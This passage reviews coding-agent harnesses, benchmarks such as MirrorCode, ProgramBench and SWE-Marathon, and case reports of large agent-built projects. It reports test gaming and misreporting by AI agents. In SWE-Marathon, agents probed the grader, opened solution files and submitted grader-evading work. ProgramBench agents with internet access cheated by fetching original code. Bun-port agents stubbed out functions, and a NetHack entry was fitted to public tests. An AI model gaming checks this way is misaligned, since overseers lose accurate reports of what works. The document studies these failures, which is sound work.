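A harness can also help an agent keep track of what it has learned and what remains to be done. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added such support to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The agent records its current theory, its findings and decisions, connections between parts of the code, and failed approaches. The harness gives the agent a short summary of these records as it works. Before the agent changes a function's interface or deletes a source file, the harness searches for callers, tests and documents that the change may affect. If the agent seems stuck, for instance if it keeps rereading the same file, a separate session checks the records for anything the agent has overlooked.

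On RefactorBench, a benchmark of changes to code structure, the share of task chains the agent completed rose from 29.4% to 35.3%. These percentages would fit 5 and 6 chains out of 17, so the gain may be a single chain. The agent improved more at updating related imports and documents, and its score on all such follow-up checks rose from 87.0% to 95.4%.

Zou and colleagues also tested bug fixing on 37 chains from another benchmark, ChainSWE, in which the agent receives several related bug reports at once. They included a competing design from *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor.

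| Harness, with Claude Sonnet 5 | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Code with StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 6 minutes |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 37 minutes |

With StateHarness, the agent fixed more bugs but also broke more behaviour that had worked before. It broke less in one chain, however, where both agents first made an overly broad change to sqlglot, a library that processes database queries. Plain Claude Code ran only the tests for the bug itself and caused ten regressions. The agent with StateHarness ran more of the existing tests, noticed a failure and narrowed its fix. In another task, the agent with StateHarness recorded that its program had missed a target, but stopped without fixing the program.

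The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness did not prevent regressions here, although the design had raised Claude Code's success rate from 69.7% to 77.2% in its developers' own tests. Extra roles therefore don't guarantee better code, though Zou and colleagues ran the competing harness themselves, and its developers might have obtained better results.

### Memory, processors and chance

Scores can shift even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processing limits. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced.

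Up to about three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score barely changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points. Agents could now use approaches that needed a bigger machine, such as installing large packages. In one statistics task, some models first installed a standard set of data science tools, and the installation ran out of memory on a small machine. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

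The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises people to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the machines match. Terminal-Bench later used the same method to set resources for version 4.0, which gives agents eight hours per task.

Some of these differences could also be due to chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a single-run score on SWE-bench Verified can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The 4.4-point gain in bugs fixed with StateHarness falls within that range, and it comes from a smaller set of tasks. The 41-point gap for Qwen3-Coder-Next is far too large for chance to explain.

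### Whether better models need harnesses less

Results on short bug fixes suggest that harnesses matter less as models improve. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The decline was less regular in another family of models. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, Inkling was the weakest of the three models, and its score varied most between harnesses.

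However, a model that already solves nearly everything has little room to improve, so these gaps would shrink even if harnesses still mattered on harder work. LoLBench avoids this ceiling. Opus 5, the strongest model there, completed between 16.2% and 26.3% of sections depending on the harness, while Kimi K3 completed between 8.3% and 11.1%. Opus 5's spread was larger both in points and relative to its average score, although each figure comes from one attempt per task.

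The choice of harness can also make a large difference for larger models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. Better models can make parts of a harness unnecessary, as Opus 4.6 did with sprints, but there is little evidence that harnesses stop mattering on tasks that are still hard for the model.

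### Whether longer tasks need harnesses more

On very long tasks, the harness may have to keep the agent from stopping early. *AutoLab* (2026) used mini-SWE-agent for tasks in which agents repeatedly try to make a program faster. Models tended to submit too early, so the researchers added instructions to keep going. *EdgeBench* (2026) tested two ways to keep GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 working for 12 hours. One gave the agent a lasting goal that it could mark as complete only after checking the result. The other restarted the agent in a loop, as Anthropic's C compiler project did. Both often beat the standard harness, which already stopped agents from quitting early, but the gains varied by task and model.

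Other evidence doesn't show that the harness's influence increases steadily with task length. BOBA-Bench agents gained nothing from other harnesses over chains of 20 requests, though each request began a new and fairly short conversation. LoLBench tasks are much larger than those in SWE-Bench Pro V2, but the relative influence of models and harnesses was similar. Variation across models was about three times the variation across harnesses in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and 2.6 times in LoLBench. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 ratio uses the square roots of its variance shares, which are roughly comparable with LoLBench's standard deviations. The two calculations differ in detail, and both cover only general-purpose harnesses.

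*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey on long-running agents, concludes that no controlled comparison has yet separated a model's ability on long tasks from the help it gets from its harness. Such a study would need to run the same models and harnesses on short and long versions of similar work, several times each, with the same budget for every harness. Without equal budgets, a harness that runs for six hours may do better than one that stops after 20 minutes only because it uses a larger budget.

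## Comparing benchmarks that give more and less support

Benchmarks also differ in their budgets and in most of what people give the agent. Two recent benchmarks, Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (developed with METR) and *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), require agents to rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 very large engineering tasks, and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) consists of paid freelance projects. The table compares these four with SWE-Bench Pro V2, LoLBench and NL2Repo-Bench, ordered roughly from most support to least. Several scores predate the newest models.

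| Benchmark | Starting code | Visible tests | Oracle | Specification | Budget per attempt | Grader | High score (date) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Full repository | Existing tests | None | Detailed description | 50 minutes | Hidden tests | 97.7% of tasks (2026) |
| LoLBench | Full repository | Existing tests | None | Design proposal | 6 hours | Hidden tests | 14% of tasks (2026) |
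| SWE-Marathon | Varies | On most tasks | Varies | Goals and acceptance criteria | 2–10 hours | Hidden tests, speed limits, a second agent | Under 30% of attempts (June 2026) |
| MirrorCode | None | About two-thirds of the tests | Original program | Documentation | 1 billion tokens or more | Visible and hidden tests | 56% of tasks (June 2026) |
| NL2Repo-Bench | None | None | None | Long, exact document | No step limit | Hidden tests | 40.2% of tests (2025) |
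| ProgramBench | None | None | Original program | Documentation | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | Hidden tests | 0.5% of tasks (May 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Client's files, if any | None | None | Client's brief | – | People | 41.3% of projects (November 2026) |

LoLBench agents start with a full repository but score far lower than MirrorCode agents, which start with no code, so the scores do not fall steadily from top to bottom.

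### Rebuilding a program with visible tests

MirrorCode's 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography. For each program, the agent gets the documentation and some example tests. It can also run the original program on any input, but it can't read the program's code or use the internet. If the documentation doesn't explain how the program handles an empty file, the agent can run the program on one to find out.

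The agent has a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs its code against the visible tests without ending the session. Epoch AI grades the finished code in a separate environment that lacks the original program, so the agent's code can't pass by calling the original. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and a task counts as solved only if the agent's version produces exactly the right output on all of them. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden, so that agents can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table.

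One target is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one for a rarely used command that edits date annotations. Epoch AI considers this near-perfect, but the task remains unsolved under its rule.

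At the launch in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Every tested model reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but none rebuilt a large one. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

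Epoch AI's regularly updated leaderboard uses a harder selection of tasks, leaving out the small programs and having agents rebuild each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Agents attempt each of these 30 tasks three times, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in its paper, which covered all 25 programs and allowed 1 billion tokens for all but the large ones.

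These budgets are unusually large. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates that the usual limits on SWE-Bench Pro correspond to between 473,000 and 16 million tokens per attempt, so 10 billion is at least 600 times as much. One run on one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days and cost $2,600. In the first results, which Epoch AI published in April, models were still making progress on the harder tasks when they ran out of tokens, according to a summary in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). The token limit may therefore have caused some of the failures in those results.

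### Rebuilding a program without tests

ProgramBench has 200 programs for agents to recreate. The shortest has 212 lines of code and the median is 8,635, but the set also includes the video tool FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. As in MirrorCode, the agent can run the original program and read its documentation, but has no access to the source code or the internet. It sees no tests, and it can write its version in any language.

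A separate agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the hidden tests, a median of 770 per program. It could read the source code, and it kept adding tests to reach lines its earlier tests had missed. In a sample of 100 programs, these tests executed an average of 80% of the code, compared with 57% for the developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the original program did not reliably pass.

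An agent resolves a ProgramBench task if its program passes every hidden test, and "almost" resolves it if the program passes at least 95% of them. For a task with the median number of tests, the 95% threshold allows up to 38 failures. In the May 2026 paper, nine models attempted the tasks using mini-SWE-agent, and none resolved any. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, almost resolving 3%. By 11 May, the leaderboard on *ProgramBench* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 with 1 of the 200 tasks resolved (0.5%) and 27 almost resolved (13.5%).

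Passing every test is a very strict standard for programs of this size. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass them all only 46% of the time.

The scores from May are also weak evidence about newer models. GPT-6 Astra passed most of the reference tests for 165 of these programs in *TestSuiteBench*, but it had a detailed specification, so that result does not show how well it would do under ProgramBench's rules.

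A ProgramBench score for Claude Fable 5, a newer model, could be misleading because it may mostly measure the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sometimes passes requests to Opus 4.8, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives its fallback rate on ProgramBench as 100%. The wording of the task may trigger the fallback, since instructions reproduced in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) call ProgramBench a reverse-engineering benchmark, which Fable 5's safeguards might treat as a risk.

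### Why the same models score so differently

Three models appear in both sets of results, so the gap between the benchmarks can't come from testing different models.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 66% of tests, on average | None |
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Language of the new program | Assigned | Agent's choice |
| Harness | Command line, editor and test tool | mini-SWE-agent |
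| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per task, on average |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 0% |
| Solved by GPT-5.5 | 44% | 0.5% |
| Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 0% |

The visible tests could explain a lot of this gap. Both benchmarks require a program to pass every test, but this is easier on MirrorCode because only about a third of the tests are hidden. The agent can check its program against the rest before it submits.

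The agents' effort also differed. On ProgramBench, they submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, usually long before the six-hour limit. GPT-5.4 averaged 16 model calls per task and typically wrote nearly all of its code in a single step. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits did not constrain the models. A longer limit alone would probably have changed little, but an agent that stops after a few dollars' worth of work has made a much smaller attempt than one that works for 14 hours. Opus 4.7's work on gotree cost about 66 times as much as its average ProgramBench task.

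Visible tests may have caused some of the extra effort, since Claude also worked much longer on Ma and colleagues' data table when it could run the grading tests. MirrorCode's harness could also have contributed, because it has a dedicated tool for running the visible tests and compacts long conversations. The effects of the tests, the harness and the amount of work are therefore hard to separate.

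The size of the programs explains only part of the difference in results. Very large programs such as FFmpeg are probably too difficult under these conditions, but half of the ProgramBench programs have fewer than 8,635 lines, about half the length of gotree. None of the nine models in the paper resolved even the smallest program. However, small programs can still have obscure behaviour, and the two teams selected their programs and wrote their tests differently.

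Both benchmarks also use public code that models may have seen in training. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed to rebuild others that did show them. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them.

Yang and colleagues tried to limit recall by making agents write in a different language from the original. Scores fell for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, rose by 4.2% for all three GPT models and hardly changed for the others. These mixed results are hard to explain if models succeed simply by copying remembered code. Press (2026), a co-author of ProgramBench, argues that near-zero scores at release show that models do not memorise the answers. Those scores do show that models couldn't correctly reproduce whole programs from memory, but a model could remember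 useful parts of a program and still fail some of its tests.

Agents with internet access can search for a program's source code instead of rebuilding the program, and both benchmarks now block the internet. Yang and colleagues gave four models unrestricted access and told them not to cheat. A panel of language models judged that three of the four had cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by finding the original code. These rates are rough because the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks.

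To isolate the value of visible tests, researchers would have to give agents the same programs with and without those tests, in the same harness and with a similar amount of work. Some benchmarks partly address this by including different kinds of task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 34 tasks that start from scratch and 35 that start from existing open-source code, with several hours for each step. Comparing the two groups would avoid many differences in harness and grading, although the tasks would still differ.

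### Behaviour that agents cannot discover

Some of ProgramBench's tests may be impossible to pass fairly. The forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives the example of seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. According to the post, the hidden tests use two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the agent does not mention. The agent can run the original program with any input, but it has no good reason to try those names. A separate agent wrote the tests and could see both commands in the source code.

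This contradicts the paper, in which Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the program's documentation. The post names a program and two commands that anyone can look up, so the audit probably missed at least one case.

A single undiscoverable command can make a task impossible to resolve, but it prevents an agent from passing 95% of the task's tests only if many of them use it. Opus 4.7 reached 95% on 3% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 13.5%. Undiscoverable commands would have to be very common to explain most of the failures to reach 95%.

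A reader of the post raised a different concern, that 79 tests for one program, about 10% of the total, had a label indicating that the original program failed them. The label also marked these tests as ignored, which matches the paper's description of how the team discarded unreliable tests, so they should not have lowered any agent's score.

John Yang, one of ProgramBench's creators, discussed the general criticism on Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2* and recalled that people had also called SWE-bench impossible when it came out. SWE-bench's later history is a good reason not to treat a low first score as a lasting limit, and GPT-5.5 resolved one ProgramBench task within days of the paper. But the comparison does not answer the objection about seqtk, because even a better model can't discover an unmentioned command by sensible exploration, although it might remember the command from training.

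Visible tests would largely solve this problem. If an agent could see two-thirds of the tests for seqtk, it would probably find both commands there and could then study them by running the original program. Epoch AI describes MirrorCode's example tests as a way to define the scope of the task.

### Several layers of grading

Desai and colleagues argue that hiding every test on very long tasks can force instruction writers to be too specific, because agents lack the feedback engineers normally have. On most SWE-Marathon tasks, agents can therefore use some visible checks, while stricter hidden ones decide the result. A few tasks have no visible tests because the required output is clear enough for agents to check it against the specification.

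In eight of the 20 tasks, the agent reproduces or extends an existing tool, for example by writing a C compiler in Rust. In five, it builds a copy of a product such as Slack or Excel. Five others involve machine learning, and two involve optimisation. Human experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours per task. Agents get two to ten hours and are not told the limit.

The grading combines tests with a review of the user interface. For the Slack copy, 129 tests cover the programming interface, 11 cover a gateway to the older chat system IRC, and three involve crashes. Another agent then operates the application on screen and grades its user interface. The final score is the lower of the two results, so an application that works correctly but has an unusable interface still fails.

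Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for 1,300 attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. The agents had a prepared machine and usually had visible checks, so missing tests alone can't explain the low scores. The tasks are large, their requirements are broad, and their time limits are far shorter than MirrorCode's.

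Attempts used a mean of 27.2 million tokens but a median of only 7.6 million, because a few used hundreds of millions. Token use depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in the general-purpose harness Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex.

When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. A bigger budget could still help, because agents that are already struggling tend to keep working and so use more tokens. In one harness, an agent made 877 identical tool calls in a row during a single attempt.

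GPT-5.5 reviewed the records of 526 failed attempts and found signs of poor validation in 524. Missing checks are easy to identify after a hidden test has failed, so this does not prove that better validation would have saved most of these attempts. Code that did not work was the main cause of 42% of the failures, and timeouts were the main cause of 31%.

The agents also tried to cheat. In 13.8% of attempts, they took at least one suspicious step, such as probing the grader or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, they submitted work designed to get around the grader. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.7. None of these 132 submissions earned credit, but a simpler grader might have accepted some of them. A benchmark with weak checks could therefore report a higher score for reasons unrelated to the support it gives. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can miss agents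 that fit their code to the visible tests.

### Freelance projects judged by people

Agents get much less support in the Remote Labor Index. Each project is work that a client paid a freelancer to do. The agent has the client's brief, but no test suite to run and no finished version to copy. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

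Most of this work is not coding. The projects include architecture, product design and video animation, as well as game development and data analysis. The index therefore doesn't measure how often agents succeed at software projects with little preparation. An agent could gain many points by making better animations without getting any better at building programs.

The way people grade the projects also helps explain why the index's top score is so much higher than ProgramBench's, even though the agent has less to work with. Many different floor plans or animations could satisfy a client, but a rebuilt program has to reproduce one particular set of outputs. The index's top score also comes from a much newer model.

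Comparing results from the same benchmark over time avoids some of these problems, because the projects and the clients' briefs stay the same. The top score on the index rose about 16-fold in 13 months without extra tests or more detailed briefs. Better models may not explain all of the increase, because the harnesses and the amount of computing may also have changed.

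## Case reports of large autonomous builds

In a large build, unlike in a benchmark, where the help is fixed in advance, engineers can add help whenever the agents get stuck. Accounts of these projects therefore record what kinds of help the engineers found the agents needed. The best-documented cases from 2026 include a compiler, a web browser, a framework for building websites and a computer game.

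| Project | Starting code | Source of the checks | Human work on the environment | Outcome | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's C compiler | None | Existing compiler tests, real programs, an established compiler | One researcher built the tests and harness | Compiles Linux, with some outside help | Code review by a compiler expert |
| OpenAI's internal product | A few templates | Agent-written tests and rules, users | Three to seven engineers over five months | Daily use inside OpenAI | Commentary only |
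| Cursor's web browser | None, but agents added libraries | Web standards, reference images, the Rust compiler | One engineer developed the harness and prompts | Shows some real pages, without JavaScript | Trial by a software developer |
| Cloudflare's version of Next.js | An existing build tool | Tests from the original framework | One engineer planned and corrected the work | Experimental, with known gaps | Commentary only |
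| Port of Bun to Rust | 535,496 lines in another language | Existing test suite | Bun's founder wrote rules and monitored the agents | Passed all tests, then 19 regressions | Tests by a company that uses it |
| Contest to port NetHack | 442,901 lines and a small skeleton | 44 public recorded games | Varied by contestant | High public scores, some much lower secret scores | Organiser's review of two entries |

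### A C compiler written by 16 agents

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in February 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

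The agents started without any code, had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Carlini specified some of the design but left the details to them. Whenever a session ended, a script started another in a fresh container. The new agent copied the shared repository and claimed a task by adding a text file to a folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. No agent managed the others, though some had special jobs such as removing duplicate code.

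Most of Carlini's effort went into the environment, especially the tests and their feedback. Carlini found high-quality compiler test suites, wrote scripts to compile open-source programs, and added tests after seeing what the agents got wrong. The test program printed only a few lines and saved the details in log files so its output wouldn't fill the agents' context windows.

Agents could also waste hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent kept its own sample from run to run, which let it recognise regressions, and the samples differed between agents. If the samples were independent, 16 samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests.

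Near the end of the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded with automatic tests on each new commit and stricter rules against commits that broke working code.

### Splitting the Linux kernel into separate problems

While many tests were failing, each agent could work on a different failure. Once the pass rate reached 99%, each agent tried to compile a different small program, such as SQLite. This division of work stopped helping when the agents moved on to the Linux kernel, which was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes.

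Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. Suppose a kernel has eight files, A to H, and Claude's compiler makes mistakes in files C and G. GCC compiles every file not listed in the table.

| Agent | Files given to Claude's compiler | Kernel | Second attempt | Finding |
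|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | Fails | C alone also fails | Mistake in C |
| 2 | B and G | Fails | G alone also fails | Mistake in G |
| 3 | D and F | Works | Not needed | No mistake found |

The first two agents can now fix different bugs at the same time. If Claude's compiler had built all eight files, all three agents would have had the same broken kernel and no indication of which file was at fault. An agent could find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds by halving the number of suspect files after each build. In the real project, some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for those pairs.

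This is the closest thing to an ablation in Carlini's account, because the same agents were stuck on the same kernel before they had the oracle and made progress afterwards. GCC had been available all along, but its value came from Carlini's idea of mixing the two compilers' output.

### What the compiler could not do

The finished compiler still needed GCC to start Linux on x86 processors. That step requires 16-bit code of at most 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version exceeded 60 kilobytes. The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were also unreliable, so the demonstration used GCC's. Even with all its optimisations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking existing behaviour.

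The result depended on the model as well as the environment. Carlini had used the same project to test earlier Claude 4 models. One of them, Opus 4.5, wrote a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. The tests and harness may also have improved between attempts, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner reviewed the compiler's code. Lattner created LLVM, a set of compiler components that many languages use. He found a competent textbook design that was largely in place from the first major commit, but several choices seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of handling C programs in general. He expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite and thought its public bug reports supported this.

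The agents started with an empty folder, but the model had probably already seen some of the best existing compilers. In his review, Lattner considers it clear that the model's training data included GCC and LLVM, and he believes that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into Rust.

### An empty repository at OpenAI

C has a published standard, decades of tests and several working compilers, but a new product has none of these. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a new product that a team at OpenAI began in an empty repository in August 2025. Codex, initially running GPT-5, wrote all the code and tests, as well as the first instruction file. After five months, the repository had about a million lines, the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

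Lopopolo attributes the slow early progress to an underspecified environment, not to Codex's abilities. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out what it lacked and had it build the missing tool or document. They arranged for each agent to run its own copy of the application, operate it in a browser and search its logs. They decided which parts of the code could depend on which others, and Codex wrote programs to enforce these rules, with error messages that explained how to fix each violation.

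The team first tried one large instruction file, but it crowded out other information and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, overviews of this kind did not help agents find the right files sooner. Such a file may be more useful in a million-line repository that the model has never seen, but Lopopolo gives no measurements.

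Codex also copied poor patterns already in the code. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up. They later wrote down general rules and had agents regularly look for violations and propose fixes.

The project started from an empty repository, but it still involved preparation. A team that grew from three engineers to seven built the environment alongside the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, and warns others not to expect similar autonomy without a similar investment. Outside commentary, such as *Harness Engineering* on Martin Fowler's website, relies on OpenAI's description of the project.

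### A browser built from web standards

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, tried a much larger group of agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Cursor engineer Wilson Lin, describes how the agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in close to a week. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once.

Cursor's first attempts at coordinating agents failed. Agents claimed tasks in a shared file but held their claims for too long, so 20 agents worked only as fast as two or three. Under a less restrictive scheme, agents avoided hard tasks. Cursor then separated planners, which created tasks, from workers, which completed them. A judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. These roles resemble those in Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator harness. Lin thinks the prompts mattered more than the harness or the model, but reports no experiment that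 separates their effects.

Nobody could steer a run after it began, so the agents relied on what they were given. Lin told the software developer Simon Willison in an interview (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026) that the repository contained the official standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The agents compared screenshots of their pages with a reference image, and the Rust compiler caught some mistakes before the program ran.

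In a demonstration, the browser loaded pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which Willison found usable but a little slow. JavaScript did not work, because an agent had switched it off while others built the engine. The agents had also added outside libraries, including one for parts of page layout, which Lin thought they should perhaps have written themselves. The instructions did not specify which libraries were acceptable.

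A million lines may also be a poor measure of progress. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a browser that one person and one Codex agent built in three days. It has 20,000 lines and displays HTML and CSS without any third-party Rust libraries, although it uses the operating system to draw images and text. The two browsers have different features, and the person directed the agent throughout, so the comparison cannot show how many of Cursor's agents were necessary.

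### Reusing another project's tests

In February 2026, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, which hosts websites, used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular framework for building them. The company had tried this before. This time, the manager had a largely working version within a week. The project took more than 800 sessions and cost about $1,100 in tokens, according to Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*.

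The agents could check their work against tests from Next.js, which has thousands of them. They also built on Vite, a tool that already handled much of the difficult work of preparing a website to run. Faulkner lists the tests and Vite as two of four conditions for success, along with good documentation and a capable model, and believes the project would have gone much worse if any one of them had been missing. This is an informed judgement, but Cloudflare did not test it.

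Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude and then regularly redirected it. Some changes looked right but did not match Next.js's behavior. Cloudflare reports that its version covers 94% of the Next.js API, which does not mean that 94% of websites would work. At launch, the software could not generate pages in advance when building a site. One customer was already using it for a public website, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* points out that Cloudflare called it experimental only midway through its announcement.

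### Translating Bun with a newer model

A later project started with far more code and a stronger model. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust. As many as 64 agents worked at a time over 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner founded Bun, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025.

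The old code served as a detailed specification. Bun's tests, which made more than a million checks, could run against both versions because they were written in TypeScript, a third language. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Agents then studied how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory, and tried the translation process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

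Even with this preparation, Sumner had to intervene. Agents interfered with one another's work by running Git commands in the same folder. When they had to make the code compile, some replaced the contents of faulty functions with placeholders. Sumner usually responded by changing the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. Two other agents reviewed each change.

All the tests passed on six platforms before the merge, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped. The team still found 19 regressions afterwards. One came from a step that the Zig code performed inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from release builds, so the step no longer ran there and some pages failed to update during development.

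Andrew Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be good enough for checking a million unreviewed lines. Kelley created Zig and has fallen out with Bun's founder, but the regressions support the objection. Still, a port mainly has to preserve existing behaviour, and the Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that Bun had in Zig. Sumner also read a lot of the new code, although nobody could review all of it closely.

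This project has better outside evidence than most of the others. The database company Prisma ran a script that made the old version leak memory and found that the new version's memory use stayed flat. Willison (2026) found traces of the Rust code in an installed copy of Claude Code (*9 posts tagged “bun”*), which supports Sumner's statement that many people were already using the Rust code.

Few projects have tests that work in any language. Anthropic's guide to code migrations describes a second project, in which agents turned a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript. They ran seven realistic scenarios on both programs and fixed every difference. Claude then wrote more tests, ran them four nights in a row, and found problems that the scenarios had missed. The agents could get the right output for any input by running the old program, but they still had to choose useful inputs.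 In *TestSuiteBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol chose inputs poorly even when it had a working program.

### Public and secret scores in NetHack

Porting can also be used to measure how far agents fit their code to the tests they can see. *Hunting Zombies* (David Bau, 2026) describes a contest to port the computer game NetHack from C to JavaScript. Contestants get the original source code, a small working skeleton and 44 recorded games. Another 44 games are secret. A port must draw exactly the same screen as the original after every keystroke, for about 22,000 screens across all the games.

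In July 2026, an agent called Xeophon led the contest's agent category. Its public score was nearly perfect, but its secret score was much lower. Another entry, lockwo, in fourth place, had a much smaller gap between the two scores.

Bau compared Xeophon's and Lockwo's code for a scene in which a knight's pony kills a zombie. Xeophon's code had a special case for a saddled pony. It generated the game's random numbers, because later events depend on their sequence, but ignored the results. It then removed the zombie without checking whether it had lost any health. Lockwo's code calculated the damage and let the zombie die when its health reached zero, as the original game does. Both versions displayed the right screens but left the game in different states.

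| After the fight | Original game | lockwo | Xeophon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony's health | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| Zombie's health when removed | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Lockwo's developer, Owen Lockwood, had changed the original game to record hidden facts, such as each monster's position and health, after every keystroke. A program compared these with the same facts in the new version and reported the first difference, along with the nearby C code. Lockwood's agent could therefore detect a wrong calculation before it affected the screen, whereas MirrorCode's agents can also run the original program but see only its output.

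This was probably one reason for the smaller gap, but we can't tell from two entries how much it helped. Lockwood also organised the work around functions in the C code and rejected changes that caused regressions. An entry with a lower public score also has less room to fall on the secret games. The contest's second phase, which ends on 31 December 2026, is a harder test of how general the code is. Contestants must match a newer version of NetHack, and they lose more points the more they change their existing port.

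### A failed port of the same game

*The Teleport Contest* (Bau, 2026) also gives a rare account of a failure. Before the contest, Bau spent four months directing agents to port an earlier version of NetHack. The agents had the full source code and recorded games that checked both the screen and every random number. They soon produced a playable game, but the number of failing recordings then stayed at about 18 for three weeks, even though the agents made around a hundred commits a day.

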